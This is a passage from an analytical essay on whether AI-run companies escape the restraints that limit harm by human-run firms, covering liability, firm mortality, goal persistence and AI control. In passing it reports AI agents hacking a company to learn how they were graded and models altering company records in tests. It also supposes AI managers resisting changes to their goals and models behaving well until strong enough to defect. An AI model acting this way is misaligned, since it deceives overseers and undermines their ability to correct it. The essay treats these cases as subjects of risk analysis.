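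At degree 3 the law could put more pressure on the directors, as it has with executives before. In 1975 the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of John Park, the president of a supermarket chain, because rats had infested one of its warehouses. Prosecutors had to prove only that he had the authority to prevent or correct the offence, not that he intended it. His fine was $250, but a similar rule with heavier penalties would give directors a strong reason to supervise their AI managers. Such a rule would not work at degree 4, where no person has the power to correct anything.

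Boing Boing's *What happens if you give an AI control over a corporation?* (2018) objects that human-run companies already behave much as LoPucki fears, and that governments may be unwilling to bring the people in charge to justice. This is a fair criticism of how governments have treated the largest banks. But Farkas and Elizabeth Holmes of Theranos both went to prison, so the threat of punishment is real for some executives, though unreliable.

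AI-run firms may be easier to investigate in one respect. Human managers often make decisions in conversations that leave no record, but a regulator could require an AI-run lender to log every instruction and decision. The logs would have to be stored where the AI managers could not edit them, because some models have altered company records in tests.

### When the model outlives the company

When Andersen collapsed, its accountants found jobs at other firms or left the profession. Some former partners later revived the Andersen name for a tax business, but nobody could reassemble the old organization, with its tens of thousands of people and their habits of working together.

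An AI-run lender would be much easier to rebuild than one run by people. Its abilities would be in the model's weights, the instructions for each agent and the stored data. Anyone with copies of these files could start a new company and run the same lender under another name. LoPucki notes that founders can form a company within an hour in some jurisdictions, and for as little as $70.

Yampolskiy (2018), in *Human Indignity*, describes how an AI-run company could create a legally separate company to commit an offence, then let that company cease to exist, leaving the original untouched. Dishonest business people already do something similar. British law responds by banning the directors of a company that has gone into insolvent liquidation from running another with a similar name for five years, with some exceptions. The ban works because a director remains the same person when the company's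 name changes. A court could ban a model instead, but someone could retrain it slightly and argue that it was now a different model.

LoPucki also points out that an AI system can keep copies in several jurisdictions, so revoking one company's charter does not affect the others. If ten jurisdictions each have a 90 per cent chance of banning AI-controlled companies, an AI with a company in each can expect one to survive. More exactly, if the decisions are independent, the chance that at least one jurisdiction allows such companies is

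1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65 per cent.

With 30 jurisdictions it is 96 per cent. Yampolskiy thinks for a similar reason that a general ban is unlikely to succeed.

But dissolution would still deprive the AI of the lender's money and loans, which would pass to the receiver. The new company would need a licence, a bank account and investors, and a surviving company in a distant jurisdiction might have no legal way to lend to the same customers.

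States can also direct sanctions at the software itself. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission made Everalbum, a photo-storage company, delete facial recognition models it had developed with customers' pictures. New York's law on chatbots for children, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, allows penalties that include shutting down a chatbot and destroying data, as Levy reports. Such an order works well if one company has the only copies, but achieves little if the weights are already public.

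### A-corps

*How to Count AIs* proposes to make AI agents easier to punish by giving them their own companies, called A-corps. A human owner would register an A-corp and give its AI manager a secret digital key. The manager could then issue limited passes to other agents. At a lender, for example, one agent might have a pass to approve loans of up to $300,000, and another might be able to read files but not spend money.

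A bank that received an instruction from an A-corp's AI agent would check the agent's pass against a public registry. The law would treat anything done with a valid pass as the A-corp's own act, so an A-corp that made loans could not escape liability by blaming a rogue agent. Investigators could use the pass to trace a bad loan to the A-corp, and then to its owner.

An agent that needs money and computing power to reach its goals has a reason to avoid having them confiscated, so the proposal does not have to assume that AI systems feel fear. For the same reason, an A-corp's manager should give wide powers only to agents that share its goals. A manager who chose badly would lose the company's assets, and badly organized A-corps would gradually disappear.

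*How to Count AIs* accepts that voluntary registration would not be enough, because a pedestrian never chooses to deal with the AI-driven car that hits her, and a money launderer prefers partners who ask no questions. The law would therefore have to require AI agents to register before doing significant business, and require banks and other companies to check that they had. If AI firms moved to lenient jurisdictions, as LoPucki fears, governments could shut unregistered agents out of American markets and stop them from buying computing power.

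Chesterman opposes making AI systems legal persons, because their makers and owners could then shift liability to systems that own nothing. Chesterman would instead require people to keep AI systems' actions traceable, supervise them and set aside money for the harm they might do. A-corps meet part of this objection, since they have assets and named human owners. But *How to Count AIs* would give those owners limited liability, at least at first, so fraud could still be profitable for the lender in the calculation above. Courts can sometimes make owners pay a company's debts if the owners left it with too little capital, and the proposal allows for unlimited liability if experience shows it is needed.

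A more serious problem is an AI that behaves well until it is strong enough to stop doing so. *How to Count AIs* replies that lawful profits would make rebellion less attractive, and that other A-corps would help defend a legal order they benefited from. This might deter an AI that wants steady growth, but it would not deter one that expects to achieve its aim before a court can act, because that AI would lose nothing if a court confiscated its property afterwards.

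### AI that obeys the law

Training AI systems to obey the law would prevent some offences instead of punishing them. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan, Janna Tay and Christoph Winter argue that AI agents in high-stakes settings, especially government, should refuse to break important laws even when the people they work for tell them to. O'Keefe and colleagues think modern models can read and reason about laws as written, whereas earlier scholars imagined programmers translating a few rules into code. Their proposal would give AI agents legal duties but need not give them rights.

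Training AI systems to refuse unlawful orders would restore some of the protection that officials and employees provide when they refuse such orders. Australia's Robodebt scheme was unlawful, so a system with this training might have declined to send out the false debt notices. Unlike a fine, the training would apply to every copy of the model, whichever company used it.

But much harmful conduct is legal, and laws are often unclear. Yampolskiy expects AI systems to search for loopholes as hackers search for flaws in software. An AI that follows the letter of the law might be very good at this, so the law-following AI that O'Keefe and colleagues propose would also need to respect a law's purpose. A dictator could use law-following AI to enforce cruel laws more thoroughly than human officials would. Whoever controls a model's weights can also undo its training to follow the law, as they can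 any other training.

### Laws against AI personhood

Idaho ruled out legal personhood for AI in 2022, followed by North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. These laws prevent a court from declaring a model a person, but they do not clearly prevent software from running a company, which is a legal person. Wyoming and Tennessee, by contrast, recognize some companies whose members govern them through software.

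A bill in Ohio goes further and would bar AI systems from owning property, bearing liability or holding a leadership position in a business (Strohacker 2025, *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis*). The ban on leadership positions would outlaw the lender at degree 3, at least if its AI managers had formal positions. The bill might still allow an AI to advise a human chief executive who approved everything it proposed, although the firm would work in much the same way.

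The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* defines AI very broadly, as any software or machine that can simulate "humanlike cognitive functions", including problem solving. This definition could cover a chess program. The bill also declares that AI systems are not sentient, but a legislature cannot settle that factual question by vote. *Ohio House Bill 469*, a post on LessWrong, questions what the bill means by consciousness and "similar traits".

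The Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 469* page still showed the bill in committee in April 2026, after hearings in October and November 2025. The bill will lapse if the legislature does not pass it before the current term ends on 31 December. The European Parliament suggested in 2017 that the most advanced robots might become "electronic persons", but the European Commission never proposed a law to do this.

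A narrower California law, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2026, forbids employers from relying solely on AI when they discipline or dismiss someone, according to *Newsom Signs First-in-the-Nation AI Worker and Consumer Protections* (2026). A month earlier, Andon Labs' staff had already reviewed Luna's recommendation to dismiss a shop worker. Such a law keeps a person involved in these decisions whatever the AI's legal status, but its value depends on whether that person has the time and information to disagree.

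### When the state needs the company

A government may have these powers and still be afraid to use them. Boeing agreed in 2021 to pay $2.5 billion to settle a charge that it had deceived regulators about the 737 MAX before the plane's two fatal crashes. In 2024 the Justice Department concluded that Boeing had broken the agreement, but in 2025 it made another deal that spared the company a conviction. Boeing is one of only two large makers of airliners in the world, and it builds military aircraft for the United States.

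If AI-run companies operated a country's banks, power grids and weapons, and paid most of its taxes, closing one of them could do more damage than the company's offence did. The government could take the company over instead. In 2008 American regulators seized the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, replaced their chief executives and kept the companies running. An AI-run company could be easier to take over, because a receiver would not have to persuade its staff to stay. The receiver could leave the AI agents in place and change their instructions, but only with access to the controls, an understanding of what the agents were doing and confidence that they would obey.

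Britain's East India Company shows that a state can dissolve a company it depends on, although doing so may take a long time. In the 1760s the company agreed to pay the government £400,000 a year, and many members of Parliament owned its shares. When it ran short of money in 1773, Parliament lent it £1.4 million and began to supervise it. Parliament ended most of its trading privileges in 1813 and the rest in 1833. After the Indian rebellion of 1857, the Crown took over its territories and its army, which had more than 200,000 men before the rebellion. The company ceased to exist in 1874.

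Some of the company's European soldiers protested when the Crown took them over, but most of its officers and officials kept working because they accepted Parliament's right to decide whom they served. At degree 4, AI systems would do the same only if someone had successfully trained them to accept such a decision.

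## The death of firms and the possible persistence of AI-run ones

Few companies last 50 years, and most end without a court or parliament deciding that they should. The law sets no limit on a company's life, and perpetual succession lets a company outlive its founders. Hobbes wanted an "artificial eternity" for the state too, through rules about who would succeed the sovereign, but he also wrote that "nothing can be immortal which mortals make".

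### How long public companies last

In *The mortality of companies* (2015), Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues studied companies on North American stock markets between 1950 and 2009. Their sample was the 26,561 companies that reported sales in Compustat, a database of company accounts. They counted a company as born when it first reported sales there and as dead when it stopped.

Nearly 6,900 of the companies were still alive in 2009, so nobody knew how long they would last. Leaving them out makes companies look shorter-lived than they are. The Kaplan–Meier method, which medical researchers also use, includes them. It takes the companies that reached each age, calculates the share that survived the next year, and multiplies these shares together. For example, if 90 per cent survive their first year and 95 per cent of those survive their second, 85.5 per cent are alive after two years.

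This method gave a half-life of about 10.5 years, meaning that half of a group of companies disappeared within that time. Two other methods that included the survivors gave 10.8 and 11.9 years, and leaving the survivors out gave 7. The death rate hardly changed with age, so a company public for 40 years was about as likely to disappear in the next year as one public for ten. Slightly fewer died in their first few years, and companies that started larger tended to live longer.

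If the death rate is constant and the half-life is *h* years, the share of companies still alive after *t* years is

0.5^(t ÷ h).

The table compares companies' half-life of 10.5 years with the half-life of 105 years they would have if they died at a tenth of the rate.

| Years | Alive with a half-life of 10.5 years | Alive with a half-life of 105 years |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 52% | 94% |
| 50 | 4% | 72% |
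| 100 | 0.1% | 52% |

The 4 per cent figure is probably a little low. The best-fitting curve levels off and implies that about 10 per cent of companies are alive after 50 years. A constant death rate also cannot explain the oldest companies. Daepp and colleagues calculated that if the world had 100 million companies, all dying at a constant rate of about 10 per cent a year, about 4,500 would reach the age of 100 but none would reach 200. Yet several companies in Japan and Europe are much older. Kongo Gumi, a Japanese builder supposedly founded in 578, went into liquidation only in 2006.

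"Death" here also includes more than business failure. Mergers and acquisitions accounted for 45 per cent of the deaths, and bankruptcy and liquidation for only 8 per cent. Most of the rest had left the stock market or disappeared for reasons the database did not specify. After a merger, the staff and factories may carry on under another name. If companies had disappeared only through bankruptcy and liquidation, at the same yearly rate, the half-life would have been about 130 years. That figure is too high, since some of the unexplained deaths were surely failures, but it suggests that organizations often continue after they leave a stock market database.

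### Abbeys, universities and states

Some organizations last much longer than companies. Rost, Inauen and colleagues collected the histories of all 133 Benedictine abbeys that had ever existed in Bavaria, Baden-Württemberg and German-speaking Switzerland for *The Corporate Governance of Benedictine Abbeys*. The abbeys had lasted 604 years on average, or 463 on a stricter count that ignores the years before 1000 and treats an abbey that closed and later reopened as two.

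Abbots faced temptations similar to those of company managers, and some lived in luxury at their abbey's expense. Rost and colleagues found that internal failures ended at most about a quarter of the abbeys. They credit the abbeys' stability to a written rule that each community could return to after a bad period, members who joined for life, and visiting inspectors from other abbeys. Abbeys also had no shareholders who could sell them. Outside forces, mainly the Reformation and governments' later seizure of church property, ended 53 per cent of the abbeys.

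Universities can be just as durable. The American university president Clark Kerr counted about 85 Western institutions that had existed since 1520 in recognizable form, about 70 of them universities. The count leaves out institutions that failed, so we cannot use it to estimate a new university's chances of survival. Long-lived institutions also change their purposes. Oxford has been teaching for more than 900 years, but in the early nineteenth century only Anglicans could receive its degrees.

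States, unlike companies, seem to age. Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023) reports that, across 324 pre-modern states, the risk of ending rose steeply for the first two centuries and then levelled off. The study itself, *The vulnerability of aging states*, adds that some states lasted for millennia. Very large states may not last correspondingly longer, as *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states* found in a computer model of Old World states.

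The abbeys lasted for centuries and kept their purpose even though every member died, so an organization does not need AI to persist for a long time. But the abbeys had to recruit and train each new generation, and outsiders with armies could always close them.

### Why firms die

Creative destruction is the replacement of existing firms by newer ones that do better. The economist Joseph Schumpeter popularized the term in 1942, and Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt shared the 2025 prize in economics for their 1992 mathematical model of it. In their model, as the Nobel Prize's *From stagnation to sustained growth* (2025) explains, a company with the best product patents it and can charge more than it costs to make, and the resulting profit gives rivals a reason to look for something better. The longer a company expects to stay on top, the more it is worth spending on research to get there,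 but more research also shortens the time each company stays on top.

More than 10 per cent of American companies close each year, and about as many start. This turnover can slow if a few companies become too dominant or if established firms block new technology.

Companies often see a threat coming and fail to adapt. A Kodak engineer built a digital camera in 1975, but Kodak earned most of its money from film and was slow to give it up. It filed for bankruptcy in 2012 and emerged the next year as a much smaller business. Some researchers think companies accumulate rules and stale relationships as they age. If this were the main reason they die, old companies would die faster than young ones, but Daepp and colleagues found they do not. Experience may make up for this inertia, or the inertia may set in early.

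Companies also lose the people who made them good. A founder retires, a few engineers leave to start a rival, and new employees learn only part of what the old ones knew. Management often cannot tell which loss mattered. Gwern Branwen's essay *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* describes a hypothetical business whose owner gets no feedback except whether it goes bankrupt. After millions of decisions, the owner would know whether the business had failed, but not which decision was responsible.

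### Why successful companies do not copy themselves

Gwern also asks why the best company of 50 years ago has not filled the economy with its descendants. Evolution needs entities that vary, a process that selects among them, and a way for the survivors to reproduce. Companies vary a great deal, and bankruptcy selects among them, but they cannot replicate themselves. A new company set up by a large one may lack whatever made its parent successful. Gwern's explanation, which Patel quotes in *What fully automated firms will look like*, is that companies are made of people, who can't be copied.

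Yudkowsky (2007), in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, made a similar argument with numbers. A gene that gives an animal a 3 per cent advantage takes about 768 generations to spread through a population, so DNA has to be copied very accurately for the gene to last that long. Much of a company's character comes from a few senior people. If each spin-off keeps half of what is distinctive about its parent, only 6 per cent is left after four generations. Yudkowsky concluded that human planning explains most of companies' complexity, and that bankruptcy adds little.

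This may underestimate how much companies copy. McDonald's has reproduced the same restaurant more than 40,000 times, although none of these restaurants is a new company that could run itself and design its own menu. Even for branches, *Reproducing Knowledge*, by Winter, Szulanski and colleagues, notes that experts disagree about whether to copy a template exactly or adapt it to local conditions. One of Yudkowsky's readers pointed out that companies can also copy one another's successful ideas without reproducing. Another replied that even proven methods spread slowly, and that decades after statistical quality control was invented, few American manufacturers had adopted it.

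### How mortality limits harm

Suppose 1,000 companies have harmful aims and each grows by 7 per cent a year for as long as it lasts. After 50 years, each surviving company is 29 times its original size. With a half-life of 10.5 years, only about 37 companies survive, and together they are hardly bigger than the original thousand. With a half-life of 105 years, about 720 survive, and together they are 21 times as large as the original thousand, because more of them have lasted long enough for their power to compound.

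Poor replication limits harm in a second way. A ruthless company's success does not produce many equally ruthless companies, because much of what made it successful disappears when its managers leave.

But competition removes unprofitable companies, which are not always the harmful ones. Camel cigarettes stayed on sale while R. J. Reynolds merged with the food company Nabisco in 1985, went through a buyout four years later, separated from Nabisco in 1999 and became part of British American Tobacco in 2017. The death of firms also comes too slowly to stop much harm; Theranos, for example, survived for 15 years. It probably limits the growth of corporate power better than it limits any particular kind of misconduct.

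A short life can even make a company behave worse. Olson's bandit takes everything if he expects to lose his territory soon, and a lender that expects to close next year has little reason to care about its reputation.

### Why AI-run firms might last longer

An AI-run lender would not lose its knowledge when staff retired, and its owners could restart it from saved files after a failure. Patel points out that an AI-run firm could also copy whole teams that worked well together. He expects AI-run firms to grow much larger than today's companies because they could coordinate so easily. Large companies lived longer in Daepp and colleagues' data.

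Its purpose could be more stable too. *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes death as a "natural brake" on values and power structures, because new generations eventually replace the people who hold them. AI systems could apply a founding document indefinitely, as if the Supreme Court could still ask Madison and Hamilton what they had meant. AI systems could likewise enforce the original instructions of the lender's founder long after her death.

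Some writers extend this argument to entire societies that stay the same for billions of years. Holden Karnofsky made such an argument but called it "pretty hand-wavy" in Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”*. A lender that lasts for a century is a far more modest possibility, and it would mostly need ordinary file storage.

Yudkowsky listed the conditions under which selection can gradually build complex features. AI-run firms would meet more of them than human-run firms do.

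| Condition | Human-run firms | AI-run firms |
|---|---|---|
| Firms replicate | Rarely | Easily, though each copy needs money and customers |
| Firms differ from one another | Yes | Perhaps less, if they rent the same models |
| Some leave many more copies than others | Hardly, since few leave any | Yes, if owners copy the most profitable |
| The same features keep paying off | Sometimes | Sometimes, since markets still change |
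| Copies inherit features accurately | No | Yes, for weights and written instructions |
| New copies appear often, for many generations | No | Possibly |

If an AI-run firm could copy itself every day, 768 generations would take just over two years. Market results would not show which copies were better that quickly, however. A mortgage lender may need years to find out which of two versions made better loans, so daily copying would mostly reproduce untested versions. An AI-run online shop could learn much faster because it would have new sales data every hour.

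Fast selection could favour better service, but it could equally favour firms that mislead customers without getting caught. Harmful selection might also take only a few generations. A reader of Yudkowsky's essay imagined self-copying machines, each with a circuit that stops it from reproducing too much. If one machine lacked a working circuit, its descendants could soon outnumber all the others. Likewise, if a thousand AI-run firms each have a limit on how much they may borrow to expand, and a copying error removes the limit from one, that firm may soon have the most copies.

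### Why they might die sooner

Copying would also help rivals. If a new lender can start with expert staff, an established lender loses the advantage of having trained people for decades. Patel expects companies to depend more on private data and intellectual property, which competitors cannot get by hiring. In Aghion and Howitt's model, better research tools would also shorten the time each company leads its market. If AI doubled the death rate of companies, only about one in 700 would last 50 years.

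Faster technology does not always have this effect. *On the Mortality of Companies*, a later study by other researchers, found that start-ups founded in 1994 and followed until 2021 survived better than businesses from 1947 to 1954, despite the spread of the internet.

An AI-run firm also depends on a model that its developer may withdraw. Anthropic moved its shopkeeper Claudius to newer models within a year, and a replacement can behave differently even with the same instructions. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to keep the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. But the promise does not require Anthropic to let anyone run those models.

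Suppliers similarly control computing power, which Patel considers the main limit on how far an AI firm can expand. In June 2025 Anthropic cut off most of Windsurf's direct access to Claude with less than a week's notice, after reports that OpenAI wanted to buy Windsurf, which makes programming tools. The purchase fell through in July. Google then hired Windsurf's chief executive and some of its researchers, and another company bought the rest of the firm. Windsurf was run by humans and could offer its customers other models, but an AI-run firm that lost access to the model running it could lose its entire management in a week.

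A lender could protect itself by running an open model on computers rented from several companies. It would still need chips, and one Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, makes most of the world's advanced ones. Suppliers could therefore end many AI-run firms at once if people still controlled the suppliers.

It is too early to tell which side is right. The AI-run shops in San Francisco and Stockholm are very young, and a human-run company has been covering their losses. The reasons for faster turnover mostly concern competition and supply, so they apply more strongly to ordinary firms in crowded markets than to an AI-run firm that owns its computers and has no serious rivals.

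### The firm, the model and the goal

Suppose a lender's AI managers aim to earn as much as possible from borrowers who are struggling to repay. The lender, the AI model and this goal could each persist without the other two.

If the lender goes bankrupt, the model may still be running a hundred other lenders. If the goal came from the model's training, it may be at work in all of them. Suppose each has a half-life of 10.5 years and they fail independently. The chance that at least one of the hundred is still operating after 50 years is

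1 − (1 − 0.037)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 98 per cent.

If the goal came only from the lender's own instructions, bankruptcy probably ends it, unless somebody copies those instructions.

Replacing the model does not necessarily remove the goal either. The new model may receive the same instructions or learn from the old one's decisions. Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues showed in 2025 that one language model can pass a preference, such as a liking for owls, to another through training data that consists only of numbers, if both started from the same weights. Whether a goal lasts therefore depends on how reliably each model passes it to the next. If the lender changes its model every year and the goal has a 90 per cent chance of surviving each change, it has a 0.5 per cent chance of surviving 50 changes. With a 99.9 per cent chance at each change, that rises to 95 per cent.

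The firm and the model can also continue after someone changes the goal. The lender's owners might rewrite its instructions and retrain the model to offer struggling borrowers easier terms. The lender might then last for centuries with the same name and much of the same software, and borrowers would have no reason to object to its survival.

The persistence of the goal is therefore what matters most for danger, but only when combined with the means to act on it. An AI following a ruthless lender's saved instructions can't overcharge anyone without money, computers and customers. Bankruptcy is useful because it takes these away, even if the file containing the instructions survives.

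Accurate copying can preserve bad goals as well as good ones. Yudkowsky discussed a proposal to encrypt the instructions of self-copying machines so that any accidental change would make them unreadable. Owners could similarly refuse to run any copy of their AI managers that differed from an approved version. This would stop the managers' goals from drifting and prevent the loss of the borrowing limit described above, but a flaw in the approved version would remain until the owners noticed it.

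Mergers, the most common way for public companies to disappear, normally need the owners' consent. At degree 3, human shareholders can sell the lender to a buyer that gives it a different goal, and they often will if the price is high enough. At degree 4, the AI managers would decide. If they wanted to preserve their goal, as Bostrom expects of a capable agent, they would refuse any buyer that might change it. They could still buy other lenders and give them the same goal.

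## Whether losing these restraints together makes a difference in kind

An AI-run lender that refused every buyer would still have to obey courts, pay for computers and compete for borrowers. Losing one restraint may therefore do little damage while the others hold. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *What's the Difference between the AI Threat and the Multinational Mega Corporation?*, suggests that AI's biggest difference from companies and states is "not of kind but of quantity". Replies point out that companies and states rely on people, contain rival factions and face others of similar strength, and that AI might escape all these limits.

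AI-run organizations are more dangerous in kind than human-run ones if society could survive and correct the worst harm that human-run organizations might do, but not the worst that AI-run ones might do. They are more dangerous only in degree if they do more harm but society can still recover. Human extinction would count as a difference in kind, and so would a dictatorship that nobody could ever remove, even if everyone lived through the coup. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) similarly distinguishes reversible from irreversible threats.

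The definition concerns the worst harm rather than the usual harm. AI-run lenders might treat most borrowers better than human-run lenders do, and AI-run armies might still expose everyone to a disaster that human-run armies would have avoided.

### The argument and its four premises

1. The six restraints have been the main limit on the harm that human-run organizations do.
2. AI running weakens most of these restraints at once.
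3. Nothing equally strong takes their place.
4. Losing several restraints removes the limit on harm instead of moving it.

If all four premises are true, AI-run organizations are more dangerous, and the difference is one of kind. The table shows roughly how much of each restraint remains as AI runs more of an organization. Its entries are judgements, and a particular organization could keep more or less of a restraint than the table shows.

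| Restraint | Degree 1: people use AI tools | Degree 2: AI works under human managers | Degree 3: AI also manages | Degree 4: no person has control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal disagreement | Intact | Mostly among managers | Weak, unless the owners give some AI agents rival aims and a veto | Weak, and no person can add a veto |
| Dependence on people | Intact | Much weaker | Mostly suppliers, customers and physical workers | The same |
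| Shared stake in the world | Intact | Managers and owners have it | Owners have it, but may not know of a danger | Nobody in charge has it |
| Slowness | Mostly intact | Depends on how carefully people approve decisions | Lost for office work, but not for physical work | The same |
| Legal control | Intact | Mostly intact | Directors can go to prison but may know little | Perhaps assets to seize, but no officers to punish |
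| Mortality | Intact | Mostly intact | Uncertain, though owners can sell or close the firm | Uncertain, and AI managers may refuse a sale |

The table only partly supports the second premise. Disagreement, dependence on people and slowness come from an organization's staff, so they are mostly gone by degree 3. The shared stake and legal control also depend on owners and directors, so some of each remains until degree 4. A board that can still replace its AI managers may be able to prevent a disaster if it learns of the danger in time.

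### Limited ability as an explanation

A mortgage lender could not destroy a country even if everyone who worked there wanted to. This suggests a simpler explanation, that companies have done limited harm because they were unable to do more.

People who assess AI models have relied on the same explanation. METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought the claim was probably right, mainly because the models had limited capabilities. They gave less credit to safeguards or alignment training, and called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their review was fairly light and relied entirely on what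 Anthropic had written. A year earlier, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) had also cited the limited capabilities of Claude Opus 4.

Limited ability cannot explain the record of the most powerful states. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm and told his superiors so. They might have doubted a warning of only five missiles anyway. But the Soviet Union had thousands of warheads, so it had the ability to start a nuclear war that night.

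For many organizations the two explanations overlap. A general whose soldiers refuse to fire is restrained by them and can do little harm without them, so it makes little sense to ask whether restraint or inability protected people. The first premise is roughly right about nuclear-armed states but mostly wrong about mortgage lenders.

If inability has been the main protection, as the simpler explanation holds, AI developers are working to remove it. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the abilities relevant to AI research are growing quickly and getting harder to measure. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the July models posed little catastrophic risk, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.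 The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) says the company had raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low".

### Slow adoption

A firm cannot become AI-run just because a capable model exists. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a talk based on a 2025 essay he wrote with fellow computer scientist Sayash Kapoor, Arvind Narayanan separates a technology's invention from the products that use it and from its spread through society. For example, language models are an invention, and a code editor built on them is a product. Early adopters use the editor to make simple apps, and people later change how they work to take full advantage of it. Narayanan sees a big gap between models and products, and says tests of a model don't show whether products built on it will be useful.

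Earlier technologies spread slowly for this reason. Thomas Edison opened his first central power stations in 1882, but American factories got much of the benefit of electricity only in the 1920s, after owners had redesigned them around small electric motors. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to remain in charge of AI in the meantime and to spend more of their working time telling AI systems what to do and checking the results. If they are right, most organizations could spend decades at degrees 1 and 2, and society could repair one restraint before the next failed.

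*AI is not normal technology*, a reply on LessWrong, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually "at first" but denies that this makes AI continuous with past technologies. A gradual start could still be followed by a change that no earlier machine could have caused, such as the replacement of managers as well as workers.

Narayanan and Kapoor have since revised parts of their view. During a test in 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents got access to the internet and hacked the AI company Hugging Face to find out how OpenAI was grading them. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) admit that they paid too little attention to dangers that arise while companies develop and test models, were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and underestimated how quickly AI could improve in particular fields such as cybersecurity.

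They still think the incident supports their continuity hypothesis, the view that AI's abilities and dangers grow without sudden jumps. The agents were bad at hiding what they had done, and the public learned about it while such agents were still far from causing serious harm. In response, OpenAI and Anthropic both reported that, to improve safety, they had slowed down reinforcement learning, the part of training in which a model practises tasks and learns from its scores (Cotra 2026, *Evidence about risk should be transparent*).

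Slow adoption is a good objection to the claim that mortgage lenders everywhere will soon be at degree 3. The AI-run shops and cafés opened so far mostly support this objection, since people still own them, supply them and cover their losses. But a difference in kind does not require most organizations to change. One government, army or AI company might be enough, and AI companies adopt their own products first. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a list in which Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, says that Claude now "leads" 26 per cent of AI development tasks. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that this was ordinary business.

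### Rivals, assessors and well-behaved AI

Other AI-run organizations might restrain an AI-run organization as employees and courts restrain companies now. Arbital points out that every corporation is surrounded by similar-sized companies, larger alliances, governments, trading partners and a public with opinions, and that the people in all of them think as fast as its own staff. A company that murdered a rival's chief executive would face all of these at once. An AI-run lender that cheated its borrowers could lose them to AI-run competitors.

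Rivalry protects the public only while the rivals are of comparable strength. Arbital gives the example of an AI project that is two months ahead of the next one, which would be a small lead between human teams. But if the leading AI becomes able to think 100 times as fast as people, it can do about 17 years' worth of thinking in those two months. Rivalry also fails to protect the public if the rivals prefer to cooperate with each other, and one reply to the Effective Altruism Forum post suggests that AI systems might feel they have more in common with one another than with people.

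Regulators could use AI too, but they would need something to inspect and a way to judge it. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the assessors had unusually good access to the company's private data. They could publish their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers move faster. This may be a good reason, but outsiders cannot check much of the assessors' reasoning.

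Even with full access, inspectors might not know what to look for in AI managers, whereas a bank inspector knows how to recognize missing money. Cotra writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has made the models safer or only better at the tests.

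AI staff could also make some restraints unnecessary by having better values than people. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, evhub (2025) compares what Claude 3 Opus and an average person would each want if they knew more and had thought for longer. He calls the choice between them "a pretty close call" and would probably pick Claude. On that view, Claude compares well with Exxon's managers or the staff of Wells Fargo. But he remains very worried about later models, and teams of well-behaved copies can still behave badly, as they did in Shen, Zhu and colleagues' AI consultancy.

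Good behaviour nearly all the time may also not be enough. RohanS (2026), in *Does most AI x-risk come from mostly-aligned models?*, is about 90 per cent confident that current AI systems try to do what their developers and users intend in the vast majority of cases. If so, he is 80 per cent confident that this will stay true up to early superintelligence, which makes 72 per cent for both. Even if both hold, he puts the risk of an existential catastrophe from misalignment above 10 per cent, because of what such systems might do in the remaining cases. Owen Cotton-Barratt tentatively disagreed, and thought that most of the risk came from AI systems that consistently had large unintended goals.

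How much the remaining cases matter depends on the organization. If AI staff went badly wrong in one decision out of every million, a lender that makes 100,000 decisions a year would have one such decision a decade on average, and could compensate the borrower. An army's bad decision could be a nuclear launch, for which it could not compensate anyone.

Kapoor and Narayanan put more hope in control, the technical and organizational measures that prevent agents from doing damage whatever their values. They think known measures would have prevented the Hugging Face incident, and they are cautiously optimistic that control can keep up with AI's abilities if companies invest enough in it. They also want the law to make AI companies liable for what their agents do. One advantage of control over good values is that people can test it against an agent known to behave badly. But the measures have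 to be working. Anthropic disclosed in its August report that one of its classifiers, programs that screen for dangerous uses, had a gap that went unnoticed for eleven months.

The third premise is therefore too strong if it means that no substitute is possible. Some substitutes could outperform what they replace. However, each works only if people have built it in advance and kept control of it, whereas a human-run firm has employees with consciences and families without anyone planning it.

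### When restraints overlap

Restraints often back one another up, as when a legal challenge ended Australia's Robodebt scheme after officials' objections had failed.

If each of the six restraints independently stops half of all harmful plans, one plan in 64 gets past all six. If one restraint disappears, one in 32 gets through, and if three disappear, one in eight does. More harm occurs each time, but the nature of the danger never changes, so on these assumptions the fourth premise is false.

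It becomes more plausible when harm spreads by itself. If harm grows by a share *g* each month and the restraints remove a share *c*, then after *t* months it has multiplied by

(1 + g − c)ᵗ.

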